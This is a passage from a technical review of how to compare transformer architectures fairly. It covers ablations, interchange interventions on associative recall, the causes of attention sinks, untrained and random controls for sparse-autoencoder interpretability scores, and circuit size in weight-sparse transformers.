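loss from removing = M(1, 1) − M(0, 1).

The results differ when the part interacts with the other changes. The invented counts of readable heads below show how large the difference can be.

| Relation between the part and the other changes | Baseline | Baseline with part | New model without part | New model | Gain from adding | Loss from removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
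| Independent | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, a researcher who only removes one of them will conclude that it does nothing. Only adding one leads to the same conclusion when both are necessary. A single ladder of variants, like the Late Fusion one, therefore can't reveal interactions.

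Allen-Zhu ran both tests on small models and synthetic tasks. With added convolutions, GLA could follow a chain of four links instead of one, and it matched or beat Mamba-2. Without its convolution, Mamba-2 fell to the level of plain GLA. The tests agree, which is good evidence that the convolution accounts for most of Mamba-2's lead over GLA. (The match between the tests is loose, because GLA gained convolutions at four points in each layer and Mamba-2 lost only one.)

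Removing Gated DeltaNet's convolution ruined its performance on mental arithmetic and on an artificial grammar, but hardly affected its ability to follow chains of links. Allen-Zhu suggests that the model's rule for correcting its memory already does some of the same mixing as the convolution, as in the "either is enough" row. These experiments measured performance, so they don't show whether models with similar scores worked the same way.

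### A part that fails on its own

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, measured attention patterns as well as performance. They replaced standard attention with simpler rules in 24-layer models of about 500 million parameters, kept the number of parameters equal, and trained the models on up to 15 billion tokens. Under one rule, each token gets a single score from its own query and key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights, so the relative weights of earlier tokens don't depend on the current token.

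| Odd layers | Even layers | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 51.9% | 38.1 |
| Single-score rule | Single-score rule | 39.3% | about 90,000 |
| Single-score rule | Standard | 52.9% | 39.4 |
| No mixing between tokens | Standard | 48.7% | 45.8 |

Random guessing gives 39.9%. The single-score rule therefore looks useless if every layer has it and harmless if every other layer does. (The one-point lead over standard attention is about the size of the sampling error.)

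The attention patterns changed too. With the rule in every layer, most heads put nearly all their weight on a few tokens in the middle of the sequence, and some scores exceeded 1,000 before the softmax. In the mixed model, scores stayed below 10 and the standard layers resembled those of an ordinary transformer. The other layers either focused on the first token or averaged over many tokens. Xue and colleagues suggest that the standard layers make training possible by keeping the scores small. That is plausible, but small scores could also result from successful training. Capping the scores in the model that uses the rule in every layer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

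The study also shows that an ablation can give a poor estimate of what a part contributes. When Xue and colleagues deleted the odd layers from the trained mixed model, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 37.5%, a loss of 15.4 points. The model trained without mixing in its odd layers reached 48.7%, only 4.2 points below the mixed model. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the deletion removed whole layers, not just their mixing. But the even layers had also come to depend on the odd ones during training, which is the usual problem with ablations.

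### How an interchange intervention works

Training variants can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, combined variants with a causal test of the mechanism. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora who led the 2023 recall study with the coarse learning-rate grid.)

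Seven architectures were trained on associative recall, with 32 key-value pairs and one query per sequence. The main models had two layers and widths from 16 to 256. All shared the same backbone, except that Mamba has no feed-forward layers. Each architecture had its own learning-rate sweep, from 0.00003 to 0.03, which matters because recurrent models learn recall only within a narrow range of rates.

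Consider the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

where the right answer is 3. The key is the first C, the value is 3, and the query is the final C. An interchange intervention, a form of patching, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sequence and save its activations.
2. Replace the key with another token and run the model again. The sequence no longer links C to 3, so the probability of 3 drops.
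3. Run the altered sequence once more, but at one position overwrite the input to the second layer with the saved activation.
4. Check whether the probability of 3 recovers.

If restoring the value position recovers the answer, the first layer must have stored the key there for the second layer to use, which is induction. If restoring the query position recovers it, the first layer had already moved the answer there and did the whole lookup. If restoring the key position is necessary, the information had not yet moved, and the second layer did the lookup. Arora and colleagues call both one-layer solutions direct retrieval.

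The table gives the average probability of the right answer at width 256, in percent.

| Architecture | Original | Key replaced | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
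| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based both use induction. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena appear to do the lookup in the first layer, but DeltaNet and Hyena barely learned the task. Based did best at width 128, with 98.9%.

The mechanisms are more certain than the ranking. Each cell comes from one selected model, and DeltaNet scored 85.3%, 55.5% and 84.8% at widths 64, 128 and 256, so a gap of a few points between it and Mamba is weak evidence that one is better. But the restored position was the same at every width where an architecture learned the task, except for Mamba at width 32, which did the lookup in its second layer.

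The shared settings may also have favoured attention. Arora and colleagues mistakenly trained every architecture with absolute position embeddings, which were meant only for attention. Without them, attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.6%, but the recurrent models generally improved.

### Following Mamba's recall to its convolution

These results seem to show that Mamba's memory update can do recall without induction. Arora and colleagues then varied the short convolution before that update in each layer, which normally covers the current token and the three before it. Mamba still learned recall when the convolution covered two or three tokens, but failed when it covered only the current token or was absent. Mamba therefore needed the convolution to provide information from at least the previous token.

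Next, they applied the intervention to the convolution's output inside the layers. Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task to some degree. In nine, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the position of the next key. In the example, it would carry the first C two places to F and also bring in the value 3, so the memory update could use the pair at that position. In the tenth model, the second layer's convolution carried the key to the value.

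So Mamba does use a form of induction, with both steps inside one layer. The first intervention missed this because it tested only the boundary between layers. Based also uses a short convolution to link keys to values and another component to look them up, but these are in separate layers. The apparent contrast between Based and Mamba therefore came partly from how a layer is defined in each design.

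A short convolution is not sufficient for recall, since Hyena also has one and reached only 29.9%. It is not always necessary either, since the one-layer Mamba of Okpekpe and Orvieto learned recall without one. The two studies used different tasks and training, and the failure that Arora and colleagues saw could have come from missing the range of learning rates that works.

The same paper's second task, associative treecall, gives another reason for caution. A random grammar generates the sequence, and the model must predict the token that heads the phrase containing a given token. The distance between the two tokens varies, so looking back a fixed number of positions is not enough. Without a convolution, Mamba at width 256 still assigned the right answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than the complete Based model (92.2%). On this task, restoring the value position recovered most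 of the performance, so this Mamba had learned two-layer induction, much as attention does.

Removing the convolution destroyed Mamba's ability to do plain recall, but on treecall it reduced accuracy somewhat and changed the mechanism. Whether Mamba needs its convolution to associate keys with values therefore depends on the task. Treecall is also easier than plain recall to solve partly from memory, because it has only 20 different tokens and some pairings are more common than others. When Arora and colleagues kept some pairings out of training, attention's accuracy was 95.6% on familiar pairings and 68.1% on new ones. Memorized pairings may also explain some of Mamba's success on treecall without a convolution.

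### Which part of softmax produces attention sinks

Researchers have also traced attention sinks to particular components. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counts a head as a sink head if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the paper's standard model, which has about 60 million parameters, 18.2% of heads were sink heads.

Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently, nearly eliminated attention sinks. But this replacement both swaps the exponential function for a sigmoid and removes the constraint that the weights sum to one. An intermediate variant separates these two changes.

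| Function | Weights sum to one | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The requirement that attention weights sum to one is responsible for attention sinks. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid while keeping this requirement made sinks more common, and then dropping the requirement removed them. To measure sinks without the requirement, the researchers rescaled the attention weights after training. The difference persisted at 1 billion parameters, where 45.1% of heads were sink heads with softmax, compared with 2.5% with the unnormalised sigmoid.

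A likely reason is that a softmax head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its attention somewhere. The first token is a good place because its value vector is small, so attending to it adds little. A test that added an extra learned key to each head, with its value fixed at zero, supports this. The extra key became a sink in 73.3% of heads, and no head still used the first token as a sink. Adding a learned value without a key left 17.5% of heads with a sink on the first token.

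*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the head should act only at a trigger token. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can't achieve a low loss on this task without a sink at the other positions. A model with ReLU attention, which doesn't normalise the attention weights, learned the task without a sink. The paper concludes that normalisation, not the task, causes the sink. But the task seems to matter too, because it calls for inactivity at most positions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the sink grew stronger as the update the model had to make at certain tokens approached zero.

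The same study found a second type of sink, in which many positions attend to one token because it holds information they use. That token's value vector is a normal size. Attention weights alone can't distinguish this type of sink from an idle head, so sinks may serve different functions in two architectures with equal sink counts.

### How much the training recipe matters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models and changed one group of settings at a time. They trained the baseline on 100 billion tokens. The table shows some of their results, measured with the same kind of sink count.

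| Change from the baseline | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Learning rate of 0.000075 instead of 0.0003 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Optimiser setting β₂ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| No loss on the first 1,024 or so positions | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 512 heads of width 8 instead of 32 of width 128 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
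| GELU instead of SwiGLU in the feed-forward layers | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head | 6.4% | 10.1 |

β₂ controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimiser's updates. Changes to the recipe alone moved the share of sink heads between 13% and 63%. If a new attention rule halved the share, its effect would be easy to confuse with that of a lower learning rate. The change of feed-forward layer also shows that a property of attention can depend on a component outside attention.

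Sun and colleagues' data only partly support their claim that the sink count is a robust proxy for how well training has gone. When they kept the learning rate nearly constant instead of lowering it, sink heads rose to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7. Leaving the early positions out of the loss removed most sinks without affecting perplexity. They take this second result as evidence that sinks help heads ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough, which fits the idea of an idle head. The table has one model per row and reports no spread across seeds, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

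Training choices had similar effects on the 60-million-parameter models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 15.2% to 41.1%, but at 5.0 the model learned poorly and had almost none. The data also affected where the sink formed. Replacing the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones left 14.1% of heads with a sink on the second token and only 2.0% with one on the first. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also identifies the choice of optimiser as a factor, since Adam tends to produce the extreme activations that often accompany sinks.

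Sinks can form without those extreme activations, although both usually occur at the same tokens. Sun and colleagues added a normalisation step after each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and left sink heads at 44.7%. Large activations may still help sinks form in standard models.

### Which property of a gate removes the sink

A gate also combines several changes. It adds a non-linear step, and it can differ between heads, respond to the current token, and close almost completely. Qiu and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter variants that lack one or more of these properties.

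| Gate | Average opening | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values instead of the output | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never less than half open | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Only the full version of the gate nearly eliminates the sink. The gate that can't close below one half keeps almost the whole sink but still achieves nearly half of the improvement in perplexity (0.126 of 0.265). The gate therefore seems to improve prediction partly through its non-linear step, while removing the sink depends on the gate being able to close. A single comparison with and without the gate would have suggested that the two benefits always occur together.

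Qiu and colleagues write that sharing the gate or moving it to the values does not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a reduction of about a third in both cases. Results from Sun and colleagues support the broader conclusion that the gate must respond to the input separately for each head. In their experiments, 41% to 44% of heads had sinks when the gates were the same for every input, and 31.2% had them when all heads shared one gate that responded to the input.

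These variants also support Rizwan and colleagues' explanation that the gates in their small models had a weak effect on the sink because the models had not learned to close them. On average, those gates were about as open as the one that Qiu and colleagues prevented from closing, which also had little effect on the sink.

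## Checking interpretability scores against untrained and random controls

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if its interpretability score doesn't depend on what the models learned. Suppose a new architecture's features score 0.85 for readability and the baseline's score 0.80. If the new architecture also scores 0.85 with random weights, its high score comes from something other than training, such as the text or the scoring method, and the gap of 0.05 is poor evidence about what either model learned. To check for this, a researcher needs to score an untrained control, a model with the same architecture but random weights, in exactly the same way as the trained model.

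Researchers were checking interpretability results against untrained and random controls before they used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a prediction, can look plausible for networks with randomised weights. It also describes tests of probes (small classifiers that read activations) on random embeddings and on control tasks with arbitrary labels.

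### How a language model scores features

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc determines when each feature is active, and the decoder matrix W_dec gives each feature a direction in the model's activation space. An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model score a sample:

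1. Collect passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe in a sentence what the passages have in common.
3. Collect new passages, in some of which the feature is active.
4. Give a language model the description and the new passages, and ask where the feature is active.
5. Compare its answers with the real activations.

In a version called detection, the language model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In another, called fuzzing, special characters mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether those are the activating ones. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that the language model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

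An interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. A feature that is active only on the word "small" could get a perfect score, even if the model doesn't use it for anything.

### Readable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

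| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's starting values | Pythia's starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Noise with the trained mean and variance | Noise with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Noise with the trained mean and variance |
| Gaussian control | New random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

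The last version should fail because a word's vector is different each time, so the features have nothing consistent to respond to. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers of each version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. They scored 100 features per autoencoder.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the Gaussian control scored near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the Gaussian control on measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations.

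A different measure did separate trained from random models. For each feature, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, among the passages where it is most active. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. The Gaussian control had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and a good description.

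The scores don't show whether a feature responds to a word's meaning or only to the token. In the step-0 version of the largest model, for example, one feature is active on the word "trainers" whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

Random networks can have such features because they don't erase the identity of the input tokens. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

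Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but z is the same, so an autoencoder can still recover it. A transformer's non-linear steps complicate this. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve such structure and some evidence that they add to it. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The problem seems to be milder in small models. Heap and colleagues report that the random versions scored relatively low at 70 million parameters and that the gap narrowed as models got larger, although in their appendix they describe the curves for the 70-million-parameter model as similar. They also note that Bricken and colleagues could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. A researcher with a small model therefore can't assume that the score works or fails without running the control.

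In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, contributors mostly accepted the data but blamed the scoring for the result. Features that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, so a random model with many of them scores well. One contributor had found a feature in a trained model that tracks position in the text, and would not expect to find it in a random one. This is consistent with Heap and colleagues' conclusion that a high average score does not establish that the features reflect learned computation.

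Whether the autoencoder or the score is at fault hardly matters for comparing architectures. If single-token features raise the score, an architecture that preserves token identity through more of its layers may look more interpretable for that reason alone. The Late Fusion Architecture might score higher this way because it keeps the original embeddings in a separate stream. The problem may be especially serious in small models, because *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, found that such features are concentrated in the first layer and become much rarer as models grow.

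Heap and colleagues studied one family of models and measured variation across seeds only at 70 million parameters. With 100 features per autoencoder, the curves could also overlap despite a modest difference.

### Random autoencoders on trained transformers

A second kind of control randomises part of the autoencoder and leaves the transformer unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, freezing the encoder or the decoder at random values in some of them. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

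The table shows their results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features per token. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant feature classifies texts, for example by sentiment, where random guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

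| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, which they measured as classification accuracy, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

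Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is too strong. Their abstract cites baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained autoencoder, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Neither baseline does as well on both tests. Across all models and layers, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons had only three seeds each, so they are weak evidence that the baselines are equally good. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

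The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value d₀ can still become

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀. Its similarity to u is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. So training can align the feature with a meaningful direction almost thirty times as closely as chance would. A stricter limit of 0.95 still permits a similarity of 0.31. Under that limit probing accuracy was 0.637 and the editing score 0.681, so tightening the constraint did lower the scores, but not by much.

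Another reason freezing the decoder is a weak test of automated interpretability is that the descriptions are about when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, which was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Their data do reveal a serious problem with the editing score, which averages two parts: whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. In Llama, one frozen autoencoder had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance but still scored 0.485, while the fully trained one scored 0.527. A reader who took zero as the baseline would wrongly conclude that both were about halfway to a perfect score.

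Probing with a single feature has a related weakness. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with 73,728 features will have some that correlate with almost any concept by chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a set of features directly from a model's output matrix, without training an autoencoder. The best single features from this set reached 0.837 accuracy, compared with 0.891 for a trained autoencoder.

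Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones.

Tests on a specific task may be more discriminating. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used indirect object identification, in which the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. The researchers changed a few features at a time to see whether the model would switch to the answer for a different prompt, and compared the autoencoders with feature sets built from labelled prompts. The autoencoders controlled the model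 less well than those feature sets, so the test can reveal weaknesses in autoencoders. Running it on frozen autoencoders would show whether it can also distinguish learned features from random ones.

A random autoencoder tests whether a score depends on what the autoencoder learned. To claim that one architecture learns more readable features than another, researchers need a random transformer, which tests whether the score depends on what the transformer learned.

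### Subtracting the score at initialisation

With the recipe and size fixed, write M(a) for the mean score of trained models with architecture a, and M⁰(a) for their mean score before training. Training raised the score of architecture a by M(a) − M⁰(a). The difference between the new architecture a₁ and the baseline a₀ in what training added is then

D = [M(a₁) − M⁰(a₁)] − [M(a₀) − M⁰(a₀)]

Rearranging the terms shows how D relates to the ordinary effect of the architecture, E = M(a₁) − M(a₀):

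E = D + [M⁰(a₁) − M⁰(a₀)]

So the gap between the trained models is the gap at initialisation plus the difference in what training added. The invented numbers below show why this matters.

| | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Baseline | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

The new model scores 0.06 higher than the baseline after training, but it scored 0.13 higher before training, so training raised its score by 0.07 less than it raised the baseline's. By this measure, the new architecture learned fewer readable features than the baseline, though a reader given only the trained scores might have concluded that it learned more.

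The 0.13 is still an effect of the architecture. For instance, an attention rule that lets each head see only the previous token produces "previous-token heads" at initialisation. These heads may be useful to someone who wants a readable model, but they come from the design rather than learning, and the researcher could have predicted them without training anything.

The subtraction is harder to interpret when the score has a maximum. In the example, the new model could have gained at most 0.26 and the baseline 0.39, so the new model's smaller gain may partly reflect this lower limit. The new model achieved 31% of its possible gain and the baseline 38%, so the baseline is still ahead, but by less.

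Subtraction also can't correct a score that doesn't measure the relevant difference. Training might replace features for single words with features for ideas that are just as easy to describe. The average score would stay the same and D would be zero, even though the models had learned a great deal. A better measure would be one on which trained models clearly differ from untrained ones, such as the number of features that have both a good description and high entropy.

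A researcher can check an interpretability score by computing it for the trained model and a set of random models, then counting how many random models score at least as well. *The Dead Salmons* notes that with 20 random models the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. If neither architecture beats its own random versions, the researcher should choose another score before comparing the architectures.

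D is noisier than E because it includes four means instead of two. If the means are independent and each has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error is 0.014 for E and 0.020 for D. Untrained controls require no transformer training, but each one needs its own autoencoder and round of scoring.

The equations assume that the untrained models have their real starting weights. Re-randomised weights are a useful second control because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, and suspect this is because the weight sizes matched. A result that holds only against step 0 might come from larger weights rather than learned structure.

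Some measures have no meaningful value in an untrained model. A model that can't do a task has no circuit for it. Heap and colleagues make the same point about how much of a model's predictive ability survives when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. The right control for an ablation is to disable other heads in the same trained model, as Xu did within layer 0.

### Measuring both models in the same way

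The autoencoders for the two architectures need the same number of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two autoencoders that differed only in seed shared 91.8% of their features when they had 512 each, 87.0% when they had 4,096 and 54.5% when they had 32,768, though the largest also had more features active at once. If one transformer had a larger autoencoder than the other, its features could look less stable for that reason alone. A larger autoencoder also offers more chances for a single feature to do well on a probing test.

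Sparsity and training data should match too. When Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia 1B on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, interpretability scores fell sharply in the later layers. The best sparsity may differ between architectures, so it is worth comparing them at several sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the performance and stability of autoencoders depend heavily on how they are trained. Researchers should therefore give each transformer's autoencoder the same number of tuning runs and select among those runs by reconstruction rather than readability.

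Scores also vary with the seed used to train the autoencoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder five times and estimated that the smallest reliable difference between two single scores is 0.016 on automated interpretability and 0.035 on one version of single-feature probing. Those thresholds cover only scoring noise. When Chanin trained four similar variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants. It is therefore necessary to train several autoencoders per transformer, each with a different seed, and to score them all with the same language model, prompts and text.

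Equal search effort matters just as much for readable heads. A researcher who spends a month studying the new model and an afternoon on the baseline will probably find more in the new one. Trying several definitions of "readable" is also risky. If five independent definitions are each equally likely to favour either model, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one puts the new model ahead. It is safer to fix the head types and thresholds in advance and run the same program on every model. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, similarly put its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules in the code, with a timestamped record, before training the networks used for the final test. When the measure is an ablation, the program must also remove the same unit from both architectures.

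People who rate features or heads shouldn't know which model each one came from. Elhage and colleagues followed this rule in their study of activation functions. Adding features from untrained versions of both models, in random order, would also show how often raters find a pattern in a random network.

Finally, a score is suspect if the new design satisfies it by construction. The untrained control reveals this only in some cases, such as the heads that can see only the previous token. Heads in the Late Fusion Architecture must attend directly to a word to use it, but random weights don't direct them to the relevant word, so the untrained model would probably score no higher than an untrained standard one. The advantage would appear only after training, so subtracting the untrained score would not remove it, even if both models had learned the same thing about the sentence. Scoring predicted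 words instead of attention would be fairer here too.

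## Weight-sparse and dense transformers: a comparison and its replications

In a weight-sparse transformer, most of the weights are exactly zero. The model has an ordinary transformer design, but a constraint during training limits how many weights can differ from zero. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2025 that such models do simple tasks with much smaller circuits than ordinary, dense models. Their comparison therefore tests the training constraint rather than a new attention rule. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison, criticised its method and tried related kinds of sparsity.

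### How training produces the zeros

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code written by larger language models. Most had eight layers and a width of 2,048. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving the same share of non-zero weights in every matrix. That share shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains non-zero. The optimiser still computes gradients for the weights at zero, so a connection removed at one step can return later.

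Sparser models need higher learning rates, and Gao and colleagues searched for the best rate in every experiment. This avoids comparing a well-trained model with a badly trained one. But their models have features that ordinary transformers lack. At several points in each layer, at most a quarter of the activations can be non-zero. A separate table supplies scores for the next token given the current one, so the other weights don't have to store those frequencies. The comparison isolates weight sparsity only if the dense models have these features too. The limit on activations matters especially because a moderate limit improved the trade-off between predictive ability and circuit size, while a strict one made it worse.

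### How learned masks find a circuit

The models had to do 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, it keeps track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Gao and colleagues define circuits in very small units. A node is a single neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or one coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they learn a mask, which determines the nodes to keep:

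x_i → m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x̄_i

Here x_i is the activation of node i, x̄_i is its average over the training text, and m_i is 1 for a node in the circuit and 0 for any other. Fixing a node at its average is called mean ablation, and it preserves any constant contribution from the node. The search goes as follows:

1. Give each node an adjustable number τ_i, and set m_i to 1 if τ_i is positive and to 0 otherwise.
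2. Adjust all the τ_i together to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
3. Rank the nodes by τ_i and find the smallest number that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Before measuring the loss, fit a scale and a shift to the model's output scores.

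Gao and colleagues tuned the search settings, such as the size of the penalty, separately for every combination of model and task. They used 256 pruning runs for each combination, so the search got as much tuning on dense models as on sparse ones. This matters because the search method has a large effect on circuit size. Learning masks produced much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

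### The sixteenfold difference and the curve behind it

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. The ratio was similar whether the circuits had to do the tasks well or only moderately well. Gao and colleagues also disabled the circuits and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

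A single pair of models would be weak evidence for a general claim, because the dense model might have had unusually large circuits by chance, or the gap might exist only at that level of ability. Gao and colleagues therefore trained many models, varying both the total number of weights and the number that could be non-zero, and plotted circuit size against loss. Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Models with more total weights had smaller circuits at the same loss. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

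Circuit size changes gradually with the strength of the constraint, as one would expect if the constraint were the cause. This pattern is harder to explain in other ways than a single difference in circuit size would be. The wider models also predicted better and had smaller circuits, so small circuits aren't just a sign that a model has learned less.

The curve wouldn't show a problem that affects all its points, such as a biased way of measuring circuits. It also depends on the length of training, since more training tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The models are matched only on loss. A sparse model took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of similar ability, so someone with a fixed compute budget would be choosing between a readable model and a far more capable one.

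### What a count of edges measures

Counting edges gives sparse models an advantage by definition. Suppose a circuit contains 20 neurons and the 20 residual coordinates they read from. In a dense model, all 400 possible connections exist. In a sparse model where one weight in ten is non-zero and the zeros fall at random, the same nodes have about 40 connections. Some of the sixteenfold difference could arise this way, without the sparse model organising its computation any differently.

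Having fewer edges still helps a person trace a circuit. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value, so it finds the quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

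The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence that the explanation applies to the full model and not only to its pruned version. It also suggests that dense models solve the task in a similar way, even though their circuits are harder to read. But for their manual explanations, Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, so other circuits may be less clear.

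### A replication on simple stories

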